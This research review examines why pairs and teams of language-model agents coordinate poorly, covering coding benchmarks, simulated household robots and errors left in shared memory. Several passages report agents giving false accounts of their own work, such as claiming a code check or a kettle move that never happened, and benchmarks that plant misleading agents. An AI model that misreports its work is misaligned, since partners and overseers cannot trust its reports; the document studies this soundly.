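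Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with an ordinary pair on 47 tasks. The single agent solved 26 and the pair solved 13. The researchers also judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks to be broken and left them out of their main results. Broken tasks make every absolute figure from the full benchmark too low, but they affect the comparison between one agent and two less, since both faced the same tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are no longer the newest models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

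### Do agents distrust what they can't check?

Khatua and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis, which they call the trust paradox, for why an agent would read that its partner is changing a file and then ignore the message. They suggest that training teaches models to be cautious, to look for evidence and to resist claims they can't verify. That is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead them, but an agent whose partner works in a separate copy of the code can't verify anything the partner reports. If Bob writes that he has added a function at line 50, Alice looks at line 50 in her own copy and doesn't find it.

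Some runs fit the hypothesis well. In one, an agent told its partner that it had renamed a function called `edit_file` and changed it to handle several files. The partner replied that it would continue "based on the current state I see", meaning the old function. Its code then broke when it received a list of files instead of one. The partner had relied on its own outdated observation rather than a correct report.

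The results with Git also fit, because Git lets an agent inspect its partner's work. It raised success on the 50 Codex tasks from 26% to 56%. Seeing a teammate's work evidently helps more than having another way to talk about it. When CooperBench removed the shared folder from the team with a lead, the number of tasks solved fell from 31 to 15, but when it removed a formal system of requests and replies, the team solved 35.

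But besides making claims checkable, Git gives the agent its partner's code, which it can run, and a tool for combining the two versions. Both would help even an agent that trusted its partner completely. Access to the code also seems to have caused trouble. In the full benchmark, 32% of pairs with Git submitted identical changes. CooperBench attributes this to agents copying each other's work until only one of the two features was left, although identical changes that contained both features would pass.

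Agents often believe claims they can't check, which is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. In one failed run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, then reported with a tick mark that it had done so. It hadn't, but its partner believed the report and built on it. Broken promises like this made up much of the 32%, and they do the most harm when the partner is too trusting. Models were also too trusting in earlier experiments. They gave up right answers because invented peers disagreed without giving reasons, and they granted access to an employee because a note asserted that he was an administrator. A general distrust of unverified claims would have prevented both mistakes.

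A narrower version of the hypothesis could still be true. Perhaps agents accept a teammate's claim when they have little evidence against it, and discount it when their own screen seems to contradict it. But several other explanations would account for much the same failures.

**The agent believes the claim but misjudges the merge.** In one run, an agent rewrote a whole class and told its partner that the merge "should combine our changes cleanly". The merge raised no conflict, but the partner's functions were missing from the result. The agent hadn't worked out what its own changes would do to its partner's, and nothing in the exchange suggests distrust.

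**The agent needs its own copy of the function to run its code.** Code that calls a partner's function will crash in a workspace where the function doesn't exist yet. An agent can prevent the crash by writing its own version, so it has a reason to do this even if it fully expects its partner to deliver.

**The agents never settle the decisions that matter.** *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) had two agents write different parts of the same piece of code without exchanging any messages, so distrust could not affect the result. One agent was told to prefer lists and the other dictionaries, which are incompatible ways of storing data, and the part of the code that showed which to use was hidden. With full documentation, the combined code passed 58% of the tests, compared with 89% for a single agent. With almost no documentation, the figures were 25% and 56%. The opposed preferences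 widened these gaps, but the results still show that two agents can score about 30 percentage points lower than one without either ignoring the other.

Chacón Sartori also had another agent try to repair the combined code. When the agent had the full documentation, the repaired code passed 89% of the tests. Adding a report of where the two halves conflicted didn't raise that score. Similarly, Bob's warning that their changes will collide may not help Alice much unless he also tells her which design they are going to use.

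A coding agent may have an accurate model of its partner but fail to use it, as in the Rock, Paper, Scissors experiments.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping Bob's claim the same and independently varying whether his message includes the code he has written and whether trusted software confirms that his change exists, without showing the code.

| | No confirmation | Software confirms the change |
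|---|---|---|
| **Bob only describes his change** | Starting point | Helps if distrust is the problem |
| **Bob also pastes the code** | Helps if missing detail is the problem | Helps in either case |

Before Alice edits anything, the researchers would ask her what the merged file will contain. If she answers correctly and then writes incompatible code, neither distrust nor missing detail explains the failure. Some of Bob's claims should be false, because otherwise an agent that believes everything would look like the ideal teammate. Since training is the hypothesized cause, the experiment should test the same model before and after it was trained to ask for evidence.

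CooperBench includes one possibly relevant comparison, in which pairs of agents with a "trust prompt" had fewer merge conflicts than pairs with a shared document (24% versus 38%) and succeeded more often (32% versus 20%). The comparison doesn't show whether the prompt is better than no prompt, or whether trust caused the difference.

### What successful pairs did

Khatua and colleagues found three habits in successful runs that were largely missing from failed ones. Each agent named the exact lines it would edit. Both explicitly confirmed who was doing what. When they disagreed about an approach, one agent spelled out complete alternatives, including what each agent would do, so the other only had to pick one.

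The figures on merge conflicts are consistent with this. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent shared a plan in its first message, and in 51.5% of the others. Agents mentioned line numbers an average of 32.6 times in runs without conflicts, compared with 22.5 times in runs with conflicts. They also asked fewer questions per plan shared in the conflict-free runs. Khatua and colleagues see the questions as a symptom of trouble, not its cause, which seems right.

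The three habits were reported as unprompted, but every agent had already been instructed to make early plans with specific line ranges. The habits also may not cause success. CooperBench looked for similar behaviour in GPT-5.5 teams and found that merge conflicts were slightly more common when agents showed it. The conflict rate was 81% when agents declared early who owned what and 71% when they didn't. It was 80% when they explicitly divided up the files and 75% when they didn't. Agents probably do these things more when they can see that their work overlaps. Dividing up files also helps little here, because the two features in a typical task need changes to exactly the same files.

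A confirmation is more informative if it describes what will change. "Got it" would have been a natural reply to the warning about the merge conflict, but "Then I'll leave that section out and use yours" commits the agent to a different plan and lets its partner tell whether the message had any effect.

Khatua and colleagues also recommend commitments that a partner can check, such as pasting the first line of a new function, which shows its name and inputs. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested a stronger version with agents that worked one after the other. The first agent wrote a small program that checked whether its feature still worked, and the second had to keep that check passing while it added its own feature. On 14 tasks where the second agent often broke the first one's work, this raised the number solved from 5 to 8. The first agent's feature survived in all three extra successes.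 On each of two other sets of tasks, the agents solved one fewer task with the checks. When agents worked at the same time, publishing checks raised the number solved only from 2 to 3 out of 14. These samples are tiny, but the mechanism is simple. The second agent doesn't have to remember or believe a message, because a failing check shows that something is wrong.

Du and colleagues apply the same idea to a team's working rules. In Relic, after repeated problems, agents propose rules, such as requiring a review of any change to a shared interface, and software enforces the approved ones. On the 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, pairs in this system solved 28, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs. Relic changes much more about how the agents work than the rules alone, so a separate test on other software projects is better evidence of what the rules do. New agents passed 25.4% of the test cases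 with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read a set of rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced the same rules. The gain from enforcement has a wide margin of error, from 0.7 to 15.6 points, but it suggests that agents don't reliably follow what they have read.

### Robots that talk more and finish less

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) studies two agents in a simulated house, much like Alice and Bob. One controls a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. They start in different rooms, and each keeps a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. A typical instruction is to put the apple on the counter and the book on the shelf. The language models all date from 2024.

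The study compares agents that can't communicate with agents that can. Sending a message takes up a turn in some versions but not in others. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Communication | Messages per task | Both agents choose the same action and target | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Messages take a turn | 3.8 | 1.5% | 52.9% |
| Same, with a prompt to write more | 4.2 | 0% | 47.1% |
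| Messages are free | 13.4 | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| Same, with a prompt to write more | 19.2 | 1.4% | 39.2% |

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call it an action conflict when both agents make the same choice at the same moment. Across the three models they tested, messages that used up a turn reduced these conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points. But they also lowered the success rate, by 18 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the table's comparison is supposed to cover 80 tasks, yet most of the success rates don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 80.

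Agents that exchange messages can conflict less and still succeed less often. Two silent agents that both set off to fetch the apple waste effort, but one of them will probably bring it. If they talk and divide the work, and one wrongly reports that its half is done, nobody does that half. When sending a message takes a turn, some of the drop in conflicts is automatic, because an agent that is writing can't make the same move as its partner. This doesn't explain the whole drop, since conflicts fell by 72 points even when messages didn't take a turn.

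One task shows how a false report can spread. The agents had to move an electric kettle to the entryway. At the first step, the robot falsely announced that it had done this. The humanoid had just searched the kitchen and correctly reported that it couldn't find the kettle. A moment later, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle was in the entryway and moved on. When the robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid told it that the job was already complete. The pair achieved none of the task's goals, whereas silent agents achieved 83% of them. Here an agent let an unverifiable message override its own search, the opposite of what one would expect from the trust paradox.

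### A mention is not a belief

To find out whether talking brought the agents' pictures of the house closer together, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared two sets for each agent $i$. The set $V_i$ contains everything it has seen. The set $B_i$ also contains everything named in the messages it has received:

$$B_i = V_i \cup \bigcup_{m \in \text{received}_i} \mu(m)$$

Here $\mu(m)$ is the set of objects, furniture and rooms that message $m$ mentions. The overlap between two agents' sets is the number of things in both divided by the number in either, so identical sets score 1. The study then subtracts the overlap in what the agents have seen from the overlap in what they supposedly believe:

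$$\Delta = \frac{|B_0 \cap B_1|}{|B_0 \cup B_1|} - \frac{|V_0 \cap V_1|}{|V_0 \cup V_1|}$$

A positive $\Delta$ is meant to show that dialogue has brought the agents' beliefs together. For Sonnet, when sending a message used up a turn, $\Delta$ was −0.15. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the negative value to mentions of things that neither agent had seen, which made up 60 to 69% of all mentions. Without them, $\Delta$ was +0.19.

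Mentions are easy to count because software can find an object's ID in a message by simple text matching and get the same answer every time, while nobody can directly observe what the model believes. But text matching misses ordinary phrases like "the lamp". When sending a message used up a turn, it found 73% of the references that a language model found, but only 15% when messages didn't use a turn.

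The larger problem is that the formula adds mentioned objects to the receiver's set but not to the sender's. Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen the same four objects, so their overlap is 1. Alice then writes that she will look for the lamp and the vase, which are in their instructions but which neither has found. The formula adds both objects to Bob's set only, so the overlap drops to 4/6, or 0.67, even though Alice has just told Bob her plan. Many of the references to unseen things may be reasonable plans like this one rather than hallucinations. The positive result without these references is also guaranteed, because mentioning something the sender has seen can only raise the overlap or leave it unchanged, so it isn't independent evidence that accurate messages would have helped.

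The measure also can't show that the agents resolved a contradiction. "There is an apple in the kitchen" and "there is no apple in the kitchen" mention the same two things, so they change the sets in the same way. If Alice has already seen the apple and the kitchen, Bob's denial doesn't change her set, whether she accepts it, rejects it or ignores it. The sets never shrink, so they can't record that an agent has given up a belief.

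To detect a resolved contradiction, researchers would need to track a claim instead of an object. Before and after every message, they could ask each agent where the kettle is, compare the answers with the simulator, and check whether the agent's next action fits its answer. This record would have shown the humanoid first reporting the kettle's location correctly and then agreeing on a false one. A similar record for Alice and the apple in the fridge would show whether she failed to update her belief or updated it and walked to the counter anyway.

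## Errors that remain in the shared record

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie keep a shared page of notes about the house. Alice has written "apple in downstairs kitchen" and Bob has written "no apple in downstairs kitchen". Someone asks the team to put a book on a shelf. They do it, and the task counts as a success, although nobody has found out which note is true. The next day Charlie has to bake an apple pie, reads only Bob's note and goes out to buy an apple when there is already one in the kitchen.

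In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it an off-query failure when a team answers the current question (the query) correctly but leaves an error in its shared state, where a later task may use it. A test that scores only the current answer can't detect this error. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports something similar for single agents. When GPT-5 played an airline's customer-service agent, a judge model flagged 32 runs that had earned full marks, and 30 of them contained real errors, such as quoting a wrong fare.

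### How OffQuery plants its errors

Wan and colleagues built a benchmark, OffQuery, to measure these failures. It has 1,310 healthcare cases, each with a medical question about a patient, and 93 disaster cases, in which the team chooses the best response to one day of a real disaster. Every question has four options.

GPT-4o splits a complete, correct description of each case so that every fact appears in only one place. In the healthcare cases, all the agents see the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while one agent holds the laboratory results, another the imaging, another the medication, and so on. In the disaster cases, the private information goes to roles such as the police or a hospital.

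GPT-4o then writes plausible evidence for one of the wrong answers. One agent gets a false private statement, and the shared context gets false details that point to the same wrong answer. The complete description would refute them, but no agent has it. The agents discuss the case, and the team gets three scores:

- **Naming the unreliable source.** A model reads the agents' final opinions and says which agent was misleading.
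- **Rebuilding the shared facts.** A model rewrites the shared context after the discussion. The team earns credit for each true fact that is in the new version and each false one that isn't.
- **The current task.** A model answers the question from the rewritten context.

Teams scored 64.7% on the current task, 43.1% on rebuilding the facts and 14.3% on naming the source, averaged over seven models and three sets of cases (two of them healthcare).

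The last figure is about what guessing would give. The healthcare sets average 7.4 and 7.6 agents per case and the disaster set 5.6, so a random pick would be right about 13% of the time in healthcare and 18% in the disaster cases, or 15% on average. The prompt even told the model that one agent was misleading. When a single model read all the original private records, it named the right agent 74.6% of the time. Discussion probably makes the misled agent harder to identify, because by the end honest agents may have repeated the false claim and the misled agent may have adopted true ones. Information about sources can also be lost in one agent's private record, but here the loss affects the whole team.

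The 43.1% score is worse than it looks, since a blank page would earn credit for every falsehood it left out. But the correct description scored only 88%, so that is the practical maximum. The next table shows where GPT-4o lost points on the healthcare cases where the true shared information is enough to answer the question.

| Situation | Shared facts rebuilt | Current task |
|---|---|---|
| One model has the full, correct description | 88.2% | 94.3% |
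| Facts split among agents, no falsehoods | 58.0% | 87.8% |
| Split, and one agent has a false statement | 54.6% | 77.2% |
| Split, and the shared context has false details | 30.1% | 70.8% |
| Split, with both kinds of falsehood | 27.3% | 66.9% |

Splitting the facts lowered the shared record's score by 30 points and the task score by only 6.5, before anyone had introduced a falsehood. Agents drop facts as they talk. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this loss in discussions of news topics. After three rounds, teams of GPT-4.1 agents had lost 68 to 73% of the facts that mattered most to the issue, and teams running on Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 had lost 28 to 38%.

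False details in the shared context damaged the record far more than one misleading agent did. Every agent's contribution passes through the shared context, and the model that rewrites this context starts from the version that contains the false details.

### When a later task needs the false fact

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between the scores to each question drawing on only part of the record, so that an error elsewhere does no harm yet. Their evidence is that false facts appeared in 61 to 72% of the explanations models gave for wrong answers, but in only 14 to 19% of those for right answers. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o wrote the false facts to support a wrong answer, and a model that has chosen an answer will cite whatever supports it.

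For the same reason, OffQuery differs somewhat from the case of the book and the apple. Its falsehoods are relevant to the current question, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to between 5% and 20% when it read them directly. So a team that answered correctly with a false fact still in its record had often given other evidence more weight or ignored the fact, without crossing it out.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers took 100 healthcare cases in which the team had answered correctly but false facts remained in the shared record. They had a model write a broader clinical plan from each record, with a diagnosis, the main alternative, the treatment and the next steps. A judge model rated 43% of these plans inconsistent with plans made from the correct record. In one case, both records led to the right answer to the original question, hypogonadism (underactive sex glands). But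 the plan from the correct record listed Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder, as the diagnosis, while the plan from the faulty record listed type 1 diabetes and included treatment for it.

The false facts may explain less than the full 43%. The faulty records had probably lost true facts as well, and the study doesn't report how often two plans made from the same correct record would differ. In another test, though, accuracy generally rose as the researchers replaced false shared facts with true ones, so the errors do cause some of the harm.

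### Contradictions that disappear before anyone resolves them

Charlie might have checked the kitchen if he had seen both notes. Teams often accidentally leave one side of a contradiction out of the record, which then looks consistent.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures, such as two revenues for the same company and year, in the documents for 11 due-diligence reviews. A lead agent divided the documents among workers and wrote a report from what they sent back. The workers collectively read both figures in 68.7% of cases. Both figures reached the lead in 24.4%, and the report flagged the conflict in 13.2%. A single agent doing the whole review read both figures less often (50.2%) but flagged the conflict slightly more often (16.2%).

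The team flagged more of the conflicts than the single agent when one worker had read both figures (34.2% compared with 22.5% on the same cases), but fewer when different workers had read them (10.0% compared with 18.9%). Each worker's summary can be accurate when the figures are split between workers, because a worker who has seen only one revenue figure has no reason to think it is disputed. The best overall result (24.2%) came from letting the lead read documents itself and decide whether to use workers.

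Memory software can also hide one side of a contradiction. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service whose developers were among the researchers. MemClaw rejects new notes that nearly duplicate old ones, and only then checks for contradictions. But a correction can closely resemble the note it corrects. "Apple in kitchen" and "no apple in kitchen" differ by one word, so a filter of this kind could discard Bob's note before the check for contradictions runs.

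### How ReGround repairs the record

Wan and colleagues propose ReGround, a six-step procedure that settles conflicts between agents before relying on anything in the shared context.

1. A model turns each agent's private record into a list of factual statements. It leaves the shared context aside for now.
2. It picks the two agents whose statements contradict each other most. The other agents supply evidence for and against each side, and a judge puts the less supported agent on a list of suspects.
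3. It repeats step 2 with the remaining agents until there are three suspects.
4. It scores how well each suspect's statements fit those of the agents who aren't suspects, and names one suspect as unreliable. It clears the other two.
5. It splits the shared context into single facts and keeps only those that the reliable agents' statements support.
6. It combines these facts with the reliable agents' statements into a new description, and answers the question from that.

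The table gives averages over the same seven models and three sets of cases. In the last column, one model read all the private records to name the source. For the other two scores, it worked from the correct description.

| Score | Ordinary discussion | ReGround | Reported relative gain | One model with direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the source | 14.3% | 58.1% | 309.0% | 74.6% |
| Rebuilding the facts | 43.1% | 73.8% | 82.9% | 87.9% |
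| Current task | 64.7% | 73.6% | 17.6% | 87.3% |

The 309.0% gain looks large because ordinary discussion did no better than guessing. The reported gains are also averages of 21 percentages, which gives a lot of weight to models that started low. The average task score rose by 8.9 points, or about 14%. Still, all three scores improved for every model on every set of cases. When the private evidence was false but the shared context was sound, ReGround still rebuilt the facts better, but it slightly lowered task accuracy in two of the 21 comparisons.

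With GPT-4o, ReGround used about 18,000 to 20,000 tokens per case, compared with 31,000 to 72,000 for ordinary discussion, in which every agent rereads what all the others have said. A plain vote used only 5,000 but was right on 23% of one healthcare set and 8% of the other. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, passing the shared context from agent to agent for correction used about 15,000 tokens and came within 3 points of ReGround's accuracy on healthcare questions. With GPT-4o, the same method fell about 10 points short.

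The last column of the table suggests a simpler way to identify the unreliable agent. A single model that read the private records named that agent more often than ReGround did with its suspects and judges. This wouldn't require extra access, because a model already reads statements from every agent in step 2.

### True facts that nobody else can confirm

Suppose Alice is the only one who has been in the cellar, and she has added "apples in the cellar" to the shared page. If her private notes don't repeat this entry, ReGround will find no support for it and delete it.

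ReGround probably drops true facts regularly in OffQuery, because each true fact is in only one place, so a true fact in the shared context has no exact counterpart in any private record. Private evidence may still imply the fact, as a pregnancy test implies the patient's sex. Otherwise, the model is supposed to answer "not enough information", and ReGround then drops the fact. The model also rates how important each fact is, but ReGround doesn't use the rating. It could follow up on important facts that lack support, as good agents do in UnCoBench when a colleague's reply is incomplete.

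Accusing the wrong agent, which ReGround does in about 42% of cases, is worse because ReGround then discards facts that only an honest agent knew and treats the false statement as reliable evidence. Telling GPT-4o which agent was misleading raised its score for rebuilding the facts on the harder healthcare set from 72.8% to 81.3%, and its task score from 66.1% to 83.7%. The correct description scored 88.7% and 91.0% on the same two measures. Deleted true facts may explain some of the remaining gap, but the study doesn't count them.

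Requiring a second source keeps out true claims in other systems too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, compared rules for deciding which claims may enter a team's memory. A rule that required two independent sources admitted only 5 to 13% of true claims, but 12 to 31% of false ones. This gap seems to arise partly because a reworded copy of a claim can pass as a second source. Admitting every claim is also risky, because an agent that answered from the shared memory alone repeated a false belief 97 to 99% of the time when nothing in the memory contradicted it.

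### Unreliable agents that back each other up

If Bob and Charlie both wrongly report that there is no apple, their statements don't conflict with each other. In step 2, Alice's statement conflicts with Bob's, Charlie supplies evidence for Bob, and Alice becomes a suspect. ReGround instructs its judge not to assume that the majority is right, but also to give more weight to several independent findings. The judge has no way to check whether Charlie's finding is independent.

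Wan and colleagues ran two tests of this kind with GPT-4o, each on 200 healthcare cases. They took the false statements from the corrupted shared context, so the statements could support each other. With three unreliable agents, accuracy was 45.2% with ordinary discussion and 60.8% with ReGround. When every agent held some false information, accuracy was 26.4% with ordinary discussion, close to guessing among four options, and 49.7% with ReGround.

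ReGround had an advantage in the first test because it treated all three of its suspects as unreliable, and three happened to be the right number. A real team wouldn't know that number. In the second test, it judged individual statements instead of agents. Both tests measured only whether the team answered the current question correctly, which a team can do even when its shared record contains errors. They therefore don't show whether the record became more accurate.

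A team may also identify an unreliable agent too late to stop its claim from spreading. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) had teams of five GPT-5.5 agents work out where an object had ended up after several moves. In one condition, an agent with key evidence left without saying anything useful, and a majority of the other four found the right place in 93 of 120 stories. When that agent made one false statement before leaving, a majority found the right place in only about 37. In the last round of discussion, 197 of the 480 statements by the remaining, honest agents still endorsed the false location, so deleting the departed agent's statement would not have corrected them.

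### Working around a conflict

Teams sometimes succeed without settling a disagreement because they find a method that doesn't depend on the disputed point. Ju, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using teams that wrote short Python programs. Each team had a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code, all using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave one coder a false belief about something the task might need, for instance that `distinct()` removes duplicates from a list, when the right function is `set()`.

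The false belief made little difference to test results. Programs by Qwen 2.5 teams passed 71.5% of their tests without it and 71.0 to 71.7% with it, depending on how the researchers had planted it. In one task, all five programs written without the false belief used `append()` to add an item to a list. When one coder believed the method was called `add()`, three of five programs avoided both methods, in one case by writing out the whole new list.

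However, deliberate workarounds explain only a little of this. Qwen's programs left the disputed knowledge unused 61.6% of the time when no coder had a false belief, and 63.1 to 64.8% of the time when one did. Most of these programs never needed it, and when one coder had a false belief, the other two still knew the right function.

Ju and colleagues conclude that teams can tolerate only a limited number of conflicts, but their experiment doesn't establish that limit. When they gave a Llama 3.1 coder ten false beliefs by altering the model's parameters, the share of attempts that produced any program fell from 99% to 62%. When they put ten false beliefs in the coder's prompt instead, the share stayed at 97%. The drop may therefore have occurred because the ten parameter changes damaged the model.

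A workaround is reasonable when it works whichever side is right and the team can check the result immediately. A program that passes its tests is correct no matter what one coder believes about `append()`. If Alice needs any fruit and there are bananas on the table, she can take a banana without settling the question about apples.

It becomes a postponed error when the false belief stays where later tasks will use it. Suppose a disputed note has a probability $q$ of being wrong, each of $n$ later tasks uses it with probability $p$, and each use of a wrong note costs $L$ steps. Checking it now, at a cost of $c$ steps, is worthwhile if

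$$c < n\,p\,q\,L$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking the note takes 3 steps, the note has a 30% chance of being wrong, one task in ten uses it, and using a wrong note wastes 20 steps. Leaving it unchecked then wastes an expected 0.6 steps per later task, so Alice should leave the note alone if only one more task is coming and check it if more than five are.

Waiting can also make the error harder to remove. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this can happen to a single agent that learns from its own records. The agent acts on a faulty rule, records what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record, even if someone has deleted the original rule. The evidence is a correlation between earlier and later rules, so it doesn't prove that one caused the other. In a team, Bob may also have moved on by the time anyone asks where he looked.

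If checking isn't worthwhile yet, Alice can keep both notes and mark them as disputed. Jlassi (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, builds this into the shared memory. Ordinary code chooses which claim to use for now based on each claim's age, its verified evidence and its source's track record on the subject. The code also keeps the disputed information and each claim's history. Charlie would then find both notes when he plans his pie, and could look in the kitchen before going to the shop.
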